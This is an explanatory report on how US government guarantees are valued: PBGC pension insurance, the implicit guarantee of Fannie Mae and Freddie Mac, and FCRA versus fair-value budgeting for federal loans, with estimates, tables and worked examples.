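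The later failure of Bethlehem Steel fits the prediction about underfunding. The company paid $354 million into its plan in 1996, $8 million in 1999 and nothing from 2000 to 2002. It last reported that the plan was 84 percent funded, but the plan was only 45 percent funded when PBGC took over in 2003, and PBGC was responsible for $3.7 billion of the shortfall. Companies close to bankruptcy are also short of cash, so the drop in payments alone doesn't show that Bethlehem was exploiting the insurance.

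### The Congressional Budget Office's price in 2005

Bethlehem was one of several steel companies and airlines whose pension plans collapsed after the stock market fell in 2000. In fiscal year 2004, PBGC's accounts showed a loss of $12.1 billion, while the federal budget, which mostly records cash flows, showed a net inflow of $247 million from the agency. The chairman of the House Budget Committee asked CBO for a better measure, and the paper by Kiska and colleagues was part of CBO's response.

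They simulated 1,179 listed companies and scaled the results up to all single-employer plans. For each company, they projected the market value of its assets, the book value of its debts, its pension assets and its pension liabilities. They inferred the starting value and volatility of the company's assets from its share price, as in the bank models. In the simulation, a company went bankrupt when its assets fell to 70 percent of its debts, and they tuned the model so that bankruptcy rates matched historical default rates for each broad credit rating.

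Kiska and colleagues assumed that pension funds held 70 percent of their assets in shares. They also assumed that a plan's liabilities rose by 20 percent when its company went bankrupt, because plans like Bethlehem's had turned out to be in worse shape than they reported. PBGC was assumed to recover only 7 percent of the shortfall from the company. Kiska and colleagues discounted claims and premiums at rates that depended on how the market had performed along each simulated path.

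| Claims arising over | Net cost without market risk | Net cost at market value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $32.4 billion | $63.4 billion |
| 15 years | $45.8 billion | $95.7 billion |
| 20 years | $55.0 billion | $118.6 billion |

The right-hand column shows what a private insurer would charge on top of the existing premiums. Market risk roughly doubles the cost. Adding PBGC's existing deficit of $23.3 billion, from plans that had already failed or were about to, brings the ten-year total to $86.7 billion.

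To cover the future claims, Congress would have had to multiply premiums by 6.5. The flat charge would have risen from $19 to $123.50 per person a year, and the extra charge from $9 to $58.50 per $1,000 of underfunding. Weak companies were getting the largest subsidy. Companies rated below investment grade would have needed premiums 18.5 times as high to cost PBGC no more per dollar of pensions than stronger companies did. Limiting stocks to 30 percent of pension assets would have saved $9.9 billion over ten years.

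These figures are much less precise than they look. When Kiska and colleagues lowered asset volatility by a fifth, the ten-year cost fell to $32.9 billion, and when they raised it by a fifth, the cost rose to $98.6 billion. Assuming that companies go bankrupt when their assets fall to 75 percent of their debts, instead of 70 percent, added $17.3 billion. Three months earlier, with the work still in progress, Holtz-Eakin had given the Senate estimates of a $48 billion ten-year cost and a fivefold increase in premiums. None of the estimates allowed for companies dropping their pension plans in response to higher premiums.

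### Default probabilities from the bond market

CBO used a model of each company's assets to project bankruptcies, while van Binsbergen and colleagues inferred the chance of default from bond prices. Suppose bonds with a certain rating yield 1.4 percentage points more than Treasuries, and investors expect to recover 65 cents on the dollar after a default. They would lose 35 cents, so the yearly risk-neutral probability of default is 1.4 divided by 0.35, or 4 percent. The result depends on the assumed recovery, and at 80 cents the same yield difference implies a probability of 7 percent.

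The sample included 1,601 plans, which held about 90 percent of all single-employer pension liabilities. Only 768 had sponsors with credit ratings. For nearly all the rest, van Binsbergen and colleagues estimated a rating from the plan's size, its funding and its mix of workers and retirees. These characteristics explained only about 16 percent of the variation in observed ratings.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also recalculated what the plans owed. The plans had discounted future pensions at corporate bond rates averaging about 6.6 percent, and reported liabilities equivalent to $1.93 trillion for the whole system, slightly less than their assets. Pensions that the government guarantees are as safe as Treasuries, so the researchers used Treasury rates, which were about half as high. This raised liabilities to $3.2 trillion and left the system, which had looked fully funded, $1.27 trillion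 short.

On this basis, the insurance was worth $358 billion after subtracting premiums. The plans do not report when their payments fall due, so this figure assumes an average of 15 years. Assuming 12 years gives $229 billion, and 18 years gives $518 billion. Raising the assumed bond recovery from 65 to 80 percent increases the value before premiums by 29 percent.

PBGC projected an average shortfall of $32.5 billion in 2022, in present value, so the market estimate was eleven times as high. Market risk can explain only part of the gap, since including it only doubled the cost in CBO's model. PBGC also looked ten years ahead, while the option calculation has no end date. Van Binsbergen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they treat default and underfunding as independent. That claim may be too strong, because they also count the whole yield gap over Treasuries as default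 risk, including any premium for bonds that are hard to sell.

### PBGC's simulation and the proposal to change it

PBGC makes its projections with the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS), which has a version for each program. PIMS generates many possible paths for the economy. For each path, it projects the plans' assets and liabilities, identifies which plans fail, and adds up the claims and premiums. This produces a range of possible balances for PBGC and an average.

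That average is an expected value, not a market price. PIMS assumes that shares grow at the return investors expect, then discounts the outcome at Treasury rates. Van Binsbergen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the stock market stands at $100 and will move to either $126 or $86, with equal chances and no interest. A promise to cover any fall below $100 pays either $14 or nothing, so its average payout is $7. But the market's average value is $106, and investors pay only $100 for it. Weighting the fall at 65 percent instead of 50 matches the $100 price and makes the promise worth $9.10. A method that valued the promise at $7 would also imply that a pension fund could create $6 of value just by buying $100 of shares.

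The proposed fix would keep the PIMS simulation but have assets grow at the risk-free rate on average, with the same spread of outcomes. The chances of bankruptcy would need the same kind of adjustment. Unlike the closed formula, a simulation could also model bankruptcies and underfunding occurring together. Mitchell (2013) reports in *Technical Review Panel for the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS)* that an expert panel had already recommended adding an option-value approach. The panel also wanted PBGC to publish more about bad outcomes, including when its assets might run out. In another outside review, Brown, Elliott and colleagues (2013) noted that a shortfall would probably arrive when the economy was weak, which matters for how high premiums should be and whether riskier plans should pay more.

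PBGC would still need the existing version to estimate its chance of running out of money, which risk-neutral probabilities would overstate.

### What happened to the two programs

The table gives each program's balance at the end of the fiscal year. The 2004 figures come from Kiska and colleagues, and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | Single-employer, $ billion | Multiemployer, $ billion |
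|---|---|---|
| 2004 | −23.3 | −0.2 |
| 2012 | −29.1 | −5.2 |
| 2014 | −19.3 | −42.4 |
| 2017 | −10.9 | −65.1 |
| 2018 | +2.4 | −53.9 |
| 2020 | +15.5 | −63.7 |
| 2021 | +30.9 | +0.5 |
| 2025 | +62.2 | +2.6 |

The single-employer program did better than projected. In the mid-2000s, PIMS projected an average deficit of $29.9 billion for 2014, with a 2 percent chance of a surplus. The actual deficit was $19.3 billion, well inside the simulated range, and the program reached a surplus in 2018. PBGC's 2012 projection missed by more. It projected an average shortfall of $32.5 billion for 2022, but the program ended that year with a surplus of $36.6 billion.

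Much of the difference arose because all these projections assumed the premiums in the law at the time, and Congress then raised them repeatedly. By 2026 the flat charge was $111 per person and the underfunding charge was $52 per $1,000, both almost six times their 2005 levels. That is close to the 6.5 times in CBO's estimate, though the increase took two decades and inflation offset part of it. Single-employer premiums brought in $4.1 billion in fiscal year 2025. At the 2005 rates, the same plans would probably have paid less than $1 billion.

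Markets accounted for much of the remaining improvement in PBGC's finances. PBGC had no investment loss between 2009 and 2021. The number of failed plans it took over fell from 193 in 2009 to 13 in 2024, although the latest counts may still rise. When interest rates rose in 2022, the program's liabilities fell by $32 billion, more than the $26 billion drop in its assets.

CBO's price may have been fair despite the surplus. Kiska and colleagues expected about $49 billion of claims from 2004 to 2014, but they also put the chance of $15 billion or less at over 40 percent. A few disastrous scenarios raised the average, and a fair price also includes a premium for bearing that risk. The model's large response to small changes in volatility does count against it, because no later law or stock market rally can explain that sensitivity. The $358 billion estimate is harder to judge because it covers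 claims far into the future. It subtracted only $27 billion for premiums, and PBGC collected $8.9 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone. Adding option values to PIMS in 2012 would have made a pessimistic projection look even worse in hindsight, but it would have given a better estimate of what a private insurer would have charged.

Kiska and colleagues erred in the opposite direction on the multiemployer program. They left it out of their model and judged its risk to be much smaller, because the companies in a plan share responsibility for funding it and the guaranteed benefits are low. PBGC's multiemployer liability was then $1.3 billion. By 2014 it was $44.2 billion, mostly because several large plans were heading for insolvency, and the program had $1.8 billion of assets to meet it. Kiska and colleagues had misjudged the risk itself, since sharing responsibility protects the insurer only while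 enough healthy companies remain in the plan.

PBGC came to expect its multiemployer program to run out of money around 2026. Congress then rescued a large mineworkers' plan in the 2020 budget, and in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 it gave PBGC general tax revenue for grants that other troubled plans do not have to repay. By May 2026, PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans covering 1.8 million people. PBGC's latest projections cover 500 scenarios. The program stays solvent beyond 2064 in 67 percent of them, and in the worst it runs out of money in 2039.

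The grants are large enough to pay full pensions through 2051, not just the guaranteed part. In 2015, PBGC estimated that 51 percent of the people in plans likely to need its help would lose some of their pension under the legal limit. Taxpayers therefore covered losses that PBGC had never insured. An analyst who priced only the legal guarantee would have underestimated the cost to taxpayers, even after correctly predicting every plan failure.

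## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before and after 2008

Before 2008, the government did not legally guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but investors lent to them as if it did. Economists' estimates of this implicit guarantee's value ranged from $2 million to $182 billion. The government had to honor the guarantee in 2008.

### Why investors expected a rescue

Both companies buy home mortgages from lenders. They pool many of these mortgages into mortgage-backed securities, which they sell to investors with a promise to cover any defaults. Before 2008 they also kept a large share of the mortgages and issued bonds to pay for them. They bore the risk that homeowners would default on any of these mortgages, but they bore the risk that interest rates would move against them only on the mortgages they kept.

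Congress created Fannie Mae as a government corporation in 1938, made it a privately owned company in 1968, and created Freddie Mac in 1970. At the end of 2004, the two had guaranteed $2.26 trillion of securities and had $1.68 trillion of their own debt. They carried the default risk on about half of all US home mortgages and held very little capital against that risk. The law required them to hold capital equal to 2.5 percent of their assets plus 0.45 percent of the securities they guaranteed, and more if they failed a stress test.

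Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's bonds had to state that the government did not back them, and in 2003 the Treasury secretary, John Snow, told Congress the same thing. Investors still inferred government backing from other facts about the companies. *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore 2005), a Federal Reserve study, lists their history and size, the government's housing goals for them, their tax exemptions and their credit line at the Treasury. Each company's credit line was only $2.25 billion, too little to save it, but few private firms have one at all. The president also appointed five of the eighteen directors on each board. The rating agency Moody's rated the companies' bonds AAA, its top rating, while grading their own financial strength lower on a separate scale.

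### Valuing the guarantee from cheap borrowing

Investors accept a lower interest rate from a company they expect the government to rescue. An analyst can estimate this discount by comparing the company's bonds with those of similar companies that nobody expects the government to rescue, then multiply it by the company's debt.

In *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 CBO study, Lucas and Phaup compared Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's debt with bonds from 70 large banking firms rated A or AA, and estimated the companies' borrowing advantage at 41 basis points. They calculated the savings on the debt the companies had added that year over its expected life, then discounted those savings to the present. For example, 41 basis points on $100 billion of new five-year debt saves $410 million a year, which is worth about $1.7 billion today at 6 percent interest. They treated the mortgage-backed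 securities in the same way and added the value of the tax and regulatory exemptions.

The subsidy to the two companies totaled $10.6 billion in 2000. Home buyers received $6.7 billion of this through mortgage rates about a quarter of a percentage point lower, and shareholders and other stakeholders kept $3.9 billion. CBO's 1996 estimate was lower, at $6.5 billion, with two-thirds going to home buyers, according to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac*. The two totals are not comparable because the 1996 study applied the borrowing advantage to all outstanding debt, but for only one year.

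Counting only new business makes the estimate rise and fall with the companies' growth. According to CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*, the subsidy reached $23 billion in 2003, up from $13.6 billion in 2000, mainly because of rapid expansion in 2001. (Both figures include the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders.)

Passmore instead valued the whole stream of benefits over 25 years, including those on debt the companies had not yet issued. The borrowing advantage was about 40 basis points, close to CBO's figure, or $5.6 billion a year on $1.4 trillion of debt. Passmore had little evidence on how much the guarantee added to the fees on mortgage-backed securities and assumed zero to six basis points, which at the midpoint adds another $0.5 billion a year. After allowing for growth and discounting, Passmore estimated the total at $122 billion to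 $182 billion. Shareholders kept $53 billion to $106 billion of it, or 44 to 89 percent of the companies' stock market value. Home buyers got a mortgage rate only about 7 basis points lower, a much smaller reduction than CBO had estimated.

### Valuing it from share prices

Lucas and McDonald (2006), in *An options-based approach to evaluating the risk of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, treated the guarantee as a put option on the companies' assets. As in the bank models, they inferred the value and volatility of those assets from share prices. At the end of 2004, the companies' shares were worth about $120 billion and had an average volatility of 30 percent. Because the companies had so much debt, this implied an asset volatility of only about 2 percent.

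They then simulated ten years of each company's future 20,000 times. In the simulation, a regulator checks the companies every quarter and closes one if its assets are worth less than 98 percent of its debts. The companies aim to keep their debts at 93 percent of their assets, but they can reduce debt only half as fast as they can add it. The simulation quadruples asset volatility if assets fall to 101 percent of debts, because at that point markets may be turbulent, hedging may become harder and managers may gamble.

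The fair price of the guarantee was $7.9 billion for ten years, or $28 billion for 25 years. Over ten years, Fannie Mae had a 6.4 percent chance of default and Freddie Mac a 4.2 percent chance. In the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes, the government would lose at least $74 billion on Fannie Mae and $48 billion on Freddie Mac.

As with banks, the price depended heavily on asset volatility. With volatility at a constant 3 percent, the price rose from $7.9 billion to $27.5 billion. The assumed jump in volatility during a crisis affected the price less, but it greatly affected the worst outcomes. The combined loss at the 0.5 percent level was $122 billion, compared with $50 billion without any jump and $159 billion with a sixfold jump. Because crises in the simulation were rare and short, the sixfold jump raised Fannie Mae's average volatility only from 2.06 to 2.10 percent, so an analyst with a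 few decades of ordinary share prices could not have told which assumption was right.

The worst outcomes also depended on how often the regulator checked. Over 25 years, checking monthly instead of every six months cut the combined loss at the 0.5 percent level from $201 billion to $91 billion. The fair price hardly changed, because the regulator caught more insolvencies but each one cost less.

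Lucas and McDonald (2010), in *Valuing Government Guarantees*, revised the model using data from the end of 2005. They now assumed that the companies could barely reduce their debts and would default at the point best for shareholders, when debts exceeded assets by 11 to 13 percent. They estimated that the guarantee was worth $65 billion over 20 years, equivalent to an annual premium of 23 to 27 basis points on the companies' liabilities. They had presented this work at a conference in 2007 but published it after the companies failed, so hindsight may have influenced the new assumptions.

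### Valuing it from a stress test

The lowest estimate came from *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag 2002), a study that Fannie Mae commissioned. It started from a new rule that required the two companies to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year disaster. In that scenario, interest rates would rise or fall by up to 6 percentage points and stay there, while mortgage losses nationwide would match the worst regional record, from loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The rule then added 30 percent to the required capital to cover management and operations risk.

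Stiglitz and colleagues reasoned that if the companies met this standard, their chance of failing had to be lower than the chance of a shock at least as severe as the one in the test. To estimate that chance, they fitted a statistical model to monthly interest rates from 1958 to 2000 and simulated three million possible futures starting from conditions in 2000. Interest rates initially fell by the required amount in 65 simulations and stayed that low for ten years in 18. None of those 18 also met the test's conditions for the yield curve (the pattern of interest rates on short and long loans). No simulation contained the required rise in rates.

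They concluded that the chance was below one in 500,000. Even if the government lost every dollar of $1 trillion in debt, its expected loss would be $1 trillion divided by 500,000, or $2 million. (Lucas and McDonald later gave the study's upper limit as $200 million, a hundred times as much.)

Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged that such rare events are hard to analyze, but argued that the expected cost would be modest even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. They also cited an earlier government test in which both companies had enough capital to survive a ten-year depression. They had only one figure a year for mortgage losses, starting in 1983, so most of their analysis used interest rates alone. They considered this cautious, because also requiring high mortgage losses could only make the scenario rarer.

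But a company can fail without every part of the test scenario happening. If mortgage losses were far worse than in the test but interest rates barely moved, the simulation would not count that as a failure. When the simulations started from conditions throughout the historical record, about 1 percent had a large enough fall in rates that lasted ten years. None did when the yield curve also had to stay within 10 percent of a set shape, though a different shape might have done just as much damage. The one-in-500,000 figure was therefore an estimate of the chance of one particular disaster, and the chance of insolvency could be much higher.

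### Why the answers differed so widely

| Study | What it measures | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO in 1996 | Benefit of special status, all debt | One year | $6.5 billion |
| Lucas and Phaup | Benefit of special status, new business only | Life of business added in 2000 | $10.6 billion |
| Passmore | Benefit of special status, current and future business | 25 years | $122 billion to $182 billion |
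| Lucas and McDonald, 2006 | Market price of covering defaults | 10 years | $7.9 billion |
| Lucas and McDonald, 2006 | Market price of covering defaults | 25 years | $28 billion |
| Lucas and McDonald, 2010 | Market price of covering defaults | 20 years | $65 billion |
| Stiglitz and colleagues | Expected loss on $1 trillion of debt | Ten-year stress test | Under $2 million |

The first three estimates measure a benefit to the companies and their customers, and the rest measure a cost to taxpayers. The benefit can be larger because investors liked the companies' bonds for reasons besides the expected rescue. The bonds were easy to sell, and banks could hold them with less capital. Suppose 25 of the 40 basis points compensated for default risk and the other 15 came from these privileges. On $1.4 trillion of debt, the privileges would save the companies $2.1 billion a year without adding to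 the expected cost of defaults.

Lucas and McDonald found another reason why the borrowing advantage overstates the cost of defaults. A company with guaranteed debt can borrow cheaply only while it survives, so it will sometimes keep paying when a similar company without a guarantee would default. The bond yields of companies without a guarantee reflect their higher default rate.

The wider measure is still useful for studying what the companies' status was worth, but not for forecasting what a rescue would cost. Other financial companies would have paid for the same privileges, so the government gave up revenue by granting them for free. Stiglitz and colleagues thought this forgone revenue made up most of CBO's estimate.

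Much of the remaining gap between Passmore's estimate and Lucas and McDonald's comes from their different assumptions about the number of years and growth. As annual rates, Passmore's estimate is about 40 basis points and Lucas and McDonald's is about 20 to 30. Marcus (2010), in *Comment on "Valuing Government Guarantees"*, thought these might be "within shouting distance" of each other.

The stress-test estimate and the option model both measure the cost of defaults, but no such adjustment can reconcile them. Stiglitz and colleagues calculated an expected loss without a risk premium, but adding one would not explain a gap this large. The estimates differ mainly in the probability of failure. Stiglitz and colleagues based it on past interest rates and mortgage losses from a fairly calm period, while Lucas and McDonald used share prices, which also reflect investors' fears about the future.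 Lucas and McDonald noted that few participants in the debate were disinterested. The companies had paid for many of the low estimates, and government bodies had produced the high ones.

Share prices can also fail to reflect risks that a company hides. Fannie Mae had overstated its profits by about $9 billion, and neither it nor Freddie Mac disclosed much about its hedging. Marcus looked for signs that this had misled investors. Before 1993, Freddie Mac kept only about one mortgage for every ten it sold as securities, while Fannie Mae kept many more, so Fannie Mae's shares should have been more sensitive to interest rates. Yet the two companies' shares behaved almost identically, both before and after Freddie Mac copied Fannie Mae's strategy, so investors may have overlooked a real difference in risk. But if investors had lacked information, the company-specific part of the share price movements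 should have been unusually small, and it was not. Marcus left the question open but suggested treating the option estimates as conservative.

### The takeover and the money since

House prices began to fall sharply in 2007, and mortgage defaults, which most analysts had considered the smaller risk, became the main threat. By early 2008, Freddie Mac's own estimates showed that its assets were worth less than its debts, and Fannie Mae was barely solvent. In July, Congress authorized the Treasury to put money into both companies, and CBO estimated the cost at $25 billion. Two months later the government placed them in conservatorship, a legal status that let it control the companies without closing them.

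The Treasury eventually put far more than $25 billion into the two companies. By early 2017, it had given Fannie Mae $116 billion and received $147 billion from it, and had given Freddie Mac $71 billion and received $98 billion. The government's net cash gain was $58 billion.

That surplus is not adjusted for how long the Treasury waited for its money or how much risk it took. If the average dollar came back after four or five years, the return was roughly 5.5 to 7 percent a year. Private investors would probably have wanted a much higher return to put $187 billion into two failing companies during a financial crisis. The companies could also earn those profits only because the government kept backing their debts. Still, the surplus means that the $187 billion does not measure what taxpayers finally lost.

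### Which estimates the outcome counts against

A single failure can change how much one should believe two competing estimates of default risk, even though it cannot refute the lower one. Lucas and McDonald put Fannie Mae's chance of default at 6.4 percent, which is 32,000 times the upper limit of one in 500,000 that Stiglitz and colleagues gave. Someone in 2006 who was 99.9 percent sure of the lower figure and gave the higher one the remaining 0.1 percent should have been about 97 percent sure of the higher figure after the takeover. Freddie Mac's failure adds little evidence, because the same housing crash brought down both companies.

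The estimate by Stiglitz and colleagues assumed that the companies would hold enough capital to pass the test and that their regulator would enforce the rule effectively. If either assumption failed, the takeover is weaker evidence about whether their probability was right. But a government estimating the cost of its guarantee has to include the chance that its own supervision fails. The simulation also was not designed to count the kind of crisis that occurred, which brought huge mortgage losses without a ten-year interest rate shock like the ones in the test.

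The takeover is much less of a problem for the option model's default probabilities, since an event with a 4 to 6 percent chance in ten years is unlikely but not astonishing. The size of the rescue fits less well. The Treasury put in about 50 percent more than the losses that each company had only a 0.5 percent chance of reaching in the 2006 model. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because the model measures the shortfall when a failed company is closed, while the Treasury kept the companies open and received shares in return. Still, Lucas and McDonald had written that the companies' distress was unlikely to be large enough to severely disrupt financial markets. In the 2010 version, losses of $165 billion on Fannie Mae and $112 billion on Freddie Mac each had a 5 percent chance over 20 years, so the actual payments were well within that version's range.

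It is a coincidence that Passmore's $182 billion estimate is close to the $187 billion the companies needed from the government. Passmore estimated 25 years of benefits to shareholders and home buyers, and would have had no reason to change the estimate if the companies had never needed a rescue. The rescue did confirm investors' long-standing belief that the government would not let the companies default on their debts.

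### Two budgets for the same guarantees

The companies are still in conservatorship and still growing. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* (July 2026) projects that they will guarantee $1.0 trillion of new mortgage-backed securities in 2027, more than half of all new federal loans and guarantees. These guarantees would save the government $12.5 billion under FCRA accounting, which discounts at Treasury rates, but would cost it $3.9 billion at fair value.

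Both figures use the same projected fees and defaults, so the $16.4 billion difference between them is the price of market risk. The fees more than cover the average loss, but a private guarantor would charge more, by about 0.4 percent of the amount guaranteed. If the risk premium were about a quarter smaller, the fair-value cost would be roughly zero.

Neither figure appears in the president's budget. The White House's Office of Management and Budget treats the companies as private and generally records only cash that passes between them and the Treasury. CBO treats them as part of the government because the government controls and effectively owns them. It uses fair value in its projections but switches to cash for the current year to match the administration's totals, as it explains in *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget*.

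Ending the conservatorship would again raise the question of how the budget should account for the guarantee. In 2025, CBO set out how it would estimate the cost of various changes to the companies' status. According to CREFC's *CBO Report Examines GSE Conservatorship Exit Costs*, a summary from a trade group for commercial real estate finance, CBO would include the cost of any explicit federal guarantee in its projections if it stopped treating the companies as government entities. If a release left investors with only an expectation of rescue, the budget could therefore omit the cost of a guarantee that bond investors still valued, as it did before 2008.

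## Federal loans and loan guarantees under two budget rules

Whether federal loans and guarantees make or lose money depends largely on whether the budget counts market risk. The two budget figures for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, one a saving and the other a cost, are the largest example. The government also lends to students, farmers and exporters, and it guarantees private loans to home buyers and small businesses. At the end of fiscal year 2024, it had $1.8 trillion of direct loans outstanding and had guaranteed another $2.2 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in *Federal Credit Programs* (2025).

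### What the 1990 Act changed

Until fiscal year 1992, the budget recorded loans and guarantees on a cash basis, so a loan looked as expensive as a grant of the same size, while a guarantee looked free or even profitable. Congress therefore found guarantees easier to justify than loans, even where a loan would have worked better.

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA) made the budget costs of grants, loans and guarantees comparable. An agency now projects all the payments it will make and receive over the life of a loan or guarantee, including fees, defaults and recoveries. It discounts them at the interest rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity and records the total in the year the borrower gets the money. The total excludes administrative costs because Congress funds them separately.

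CRS gives the example of $100 million in loans that borrowers repay over three years. After $1 million of defaults each year, the government expects to receive $35 million, $34 million and $34 million. At Treasury rates of 0.25 to 1 percent, these payments are worth $101.6 million today, so the budget records a saving of $1.6 million. At market rates of 1.75 to 2.5 percent, they are worth $98.7 million, and the saving becomes a cost of $1.3 million.

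The estimate also limits how much an agency can lend. If Congress appropriates $10 million for a program with a subsidy rate of 5 percent, the agency can lend $200 million. At a subsidy rate of 2 percent, the same appropriation supports $500 million of loans, and if the rate is zero or negative, the appropriation sets no limit. Agencies therefore benefit from low estimates, as Falkenheim points out, and often argue over them with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve them. An agency that underestimates the cost does not have to ask Congress for more money later, because the law provides it automatically.

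FCRA estimates include the average cost of defaults, although critics sometimes suggest otherwise. For example, the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, writes in *Hidden Liabilities* (2026) that the official rules often in effect assume borrowers will not default. The rules do, however, leave out the extra compensation that investors would want because defaults are concentrated in recessions.

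### Two ways to add market risk

CBO's first method raises the discount rate. CBO looks for private loans in the same sector with similar maturity and default risk, and takes the gap between their interest rate and the Treasury rate. It then subtracts the part that covers expected defaults and the part that compensates investors for holding an asset that is hard to sell. It adds the remainder, the risk premium, to the Treasury rate.

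For guarantees, CBO values the underlying loan twice, once with the guarantee at the Treasury rate and once without it at the higher rate. The difference is the value of the guarantee. CBO uses this method because discounting the government's payout at a higher rate would make the guarantee look cheaper.

The second method keeps the Treasury rate and multiplies projected losses by a loss multiple. With a multiple of 2, each dollar of expected loss counts as two. CBO derives the multiple by comparing the risk premium on loans with their loss rate, which is the default rate times the share of the money in defaulted loans that lenders don't recover. If 10 percent of loans default and lenders recover 90 percent of the money in those loans, the loss rate is 1 percent.

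CBO uses the first method, changing the discount rate, for housing and real estate programs. It is easier, and the two methods should give similar results because private mortgages have similar maturities to government-backed ones. For student, commercial and consumer loans, CBO uses loss multiples, which fit the data better and can handle long maturities and unusual repayment schedules. For student loans with payments tied to income, CBO also adjusts its projection of borrowers' wages for market risk, because these borrowers may owe less each month in a weak economy without defaulting.

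### One guarantee under each rule

Suppose the government guarantees a $100 loan for a year. It collects a fee of $2.50 now and expects to pay $2 for losses at the end of the year. The Treasury rate is 4 percent.

| Budget rule | Calculation | Cost recorded now |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Fee received this year | −$2.50 |
| FCRA | $2 / 1.04 − $2.50 | −$0.58 |
| Fair value, loss multiple of 2 | (2 × $2) / 1.04 − $2.50 | +$1.35 |

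The cash budget shows a gain of $2.50 this year and a cost of $2 next year. FCRA discounts both amounts to the present and shows a net gain of 58 cents. At fair value, the guarantee is worth $3.85, so by charging $2.50 for it, the government has given away $1.35.

Changing the discount rate gives the same result if the risk premium matches the loss multiple. Suppose the borrower promises to repay $104. With the guarantee, the loan is worth $104 / 1.04, or $100. Without it, the lender expects to receive $102, which is worth $96.15 at a discount rate of 6.08 percent. The difference is again $3.85.

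In this example, the fee covers the fair value of the guarantee only if the loss multiple is 1.3 or less. An analyst who knows that private guarantors would charge more than 1.3 times the average loss can therefore conclude that the government is subsidizing the loan, even without knowing the exact multiple.

### The 2027 estimates

CBO made both calculations for the 94 programs through which the government proposes to lend or guarantee $1.9 trillion in 2027. It estimates that this credit will save the government $15.3 billion over its lifetime under FCRA procedures but cost $51.9 billion at fair value. The average subsidy rate is −0.8 percent under FCRA and 2.7 percent at fair value.

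| Type of credit | Amount | FCRA cost | Fair-value cost | FCRA subsidy rate | Fair-value subsidy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and real estate | $1.6 trillion | −$19.2 billion | $19.2 billion | −1.2% | 1.2% |
| Commercial | $226 billion | $0.2 billion | $19.0 billion | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| Student | $80 billion | $3.6 billion | $13.7 billion | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Consumer | $7 million | $3.8 million | $4.8 million | 54.5% | 68.7% |

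Housing programs account for more than half of the $67.2 billion gap because they are so large. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac alone account for about a quarter of the gap. Commercial loan programs are much smaller but carry far more market risk per dollar. Market risk adds the most to the estimated cost of guarantees on the borrowing of small business investment companies, which use the money for long-term investments in small firms. It adds 20.8 percentage points, or $20.80 per $100 of credit.

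The choice of rule also changes which programs appear free. Under FCRA procedures, 55 of the 94 programs have a subsidy rate of about zero or below. Thirty of those 55 have a positive subsidy rate at fair value, so Congress could expand them at no apparent cost under FCRA even though they give borrowers something a private lender would charge for.

The total gap is fairly stable from year to year. CBO (2026) estimated it at $65.1 billion for the credit it expected in 2026. The National Taxpayers Union compiled figures from CBO's annual reports for 2018 to 2026. In those figures, the average FCRA subsidy rate ranged from −3.1 to 0.7 percent and was above zero only in 2024 and 2025. The fair-value rate ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 percent.

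### How far off the estimates could be

CBO tested how much its results depend on the price of market risk. Raising or lowering the risk premium by 10 percent put the fair-value cost of housing credit between $15.6 billion and $22.8 billion. For commercial loans, adding or subtracting 0.5 from the loss multiples gave $15.4 billion to $22.5 billion. For student loans, a similar test that also varied the wage adjustment gave $10.0 billion to $17.5 billion. Even with all three at the low end, the total would be $41 billion. If the cost changes in proportion to the risk premium, the total would reach zero only if the premium were about three-quarters smaller.

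The commercial range also shows roughly how much weight CBO gives to market risk. Changing the multiple by 0.5 changes the cost by about $3.5 billion, which implies expected losses of about $7 billion. The $18.7 billion gap between the two measures is therefore about $2.60 of risk premium for each dollar of expected loss, compared with one dollar in the example with a multiple of 2.

These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty. CBO chose 10 percent partly because the risk premium on stocks usually changes by less than that in a year. That choice accounts for little of the uncertainty about whether CBO has picked the right private loans for comparison. Most federal borrowers cannot get similar credit from private lenders, so CBO has to use substitutes. For business loans, it uses corporate bonds with the same maturity and default rate, but investors might charge a small firm more than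 a large corporation even if both were equally likely to default.

CBO could also subtract too much or too little for the premium on hard-to-sell assets. At the worst point of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, some bundles of student loans sold for 80 cents on the dollar, although the government had guaranteed 97 percent of their value. Defaults could explain only a few cents of that discount. In normal times this premium can be tiny, about one or two hundredths of a percentage point on older Treasury securities. Falkenheim thinks both problems make the estimates imprecise but don't consistently push them in one direction.

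Some of CBO's estimates may be wrong. A negative fair-value subsidy rate means that a private lender could make a profit on the same terms, so such rates should be rare. Yet CBO estimates a rate of −15.1 percent for one group of loans to graduate students, and negative rates for some rural electricity loans and apartment mortgages. CBO says these estimates could be correct, because entering the market may be expensive for private lenders, the opportunity may not last, or the government may be able to collect debts in ways that private lenders cannot. But it also says that it may have underestimated the risk premium, for lack of comparable assets, or understated the cost by leaving out administrative expenses.

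Errors in projected losses change the fair-value cost more than the FCRA cost. If the expected loss in the $100 example were $3 instead of $2, the FCRA cost would rise by 96 cents and the fair-value cost by $1.92. Similarly, the subsidy rate for the Energy Department's Section 1703 loans for innovative technologies fell by 10.7 percentage points under FCRA and 22.4 points at fair value between CBO's January and July 2026 reports, mainly because projected default rates were lower.

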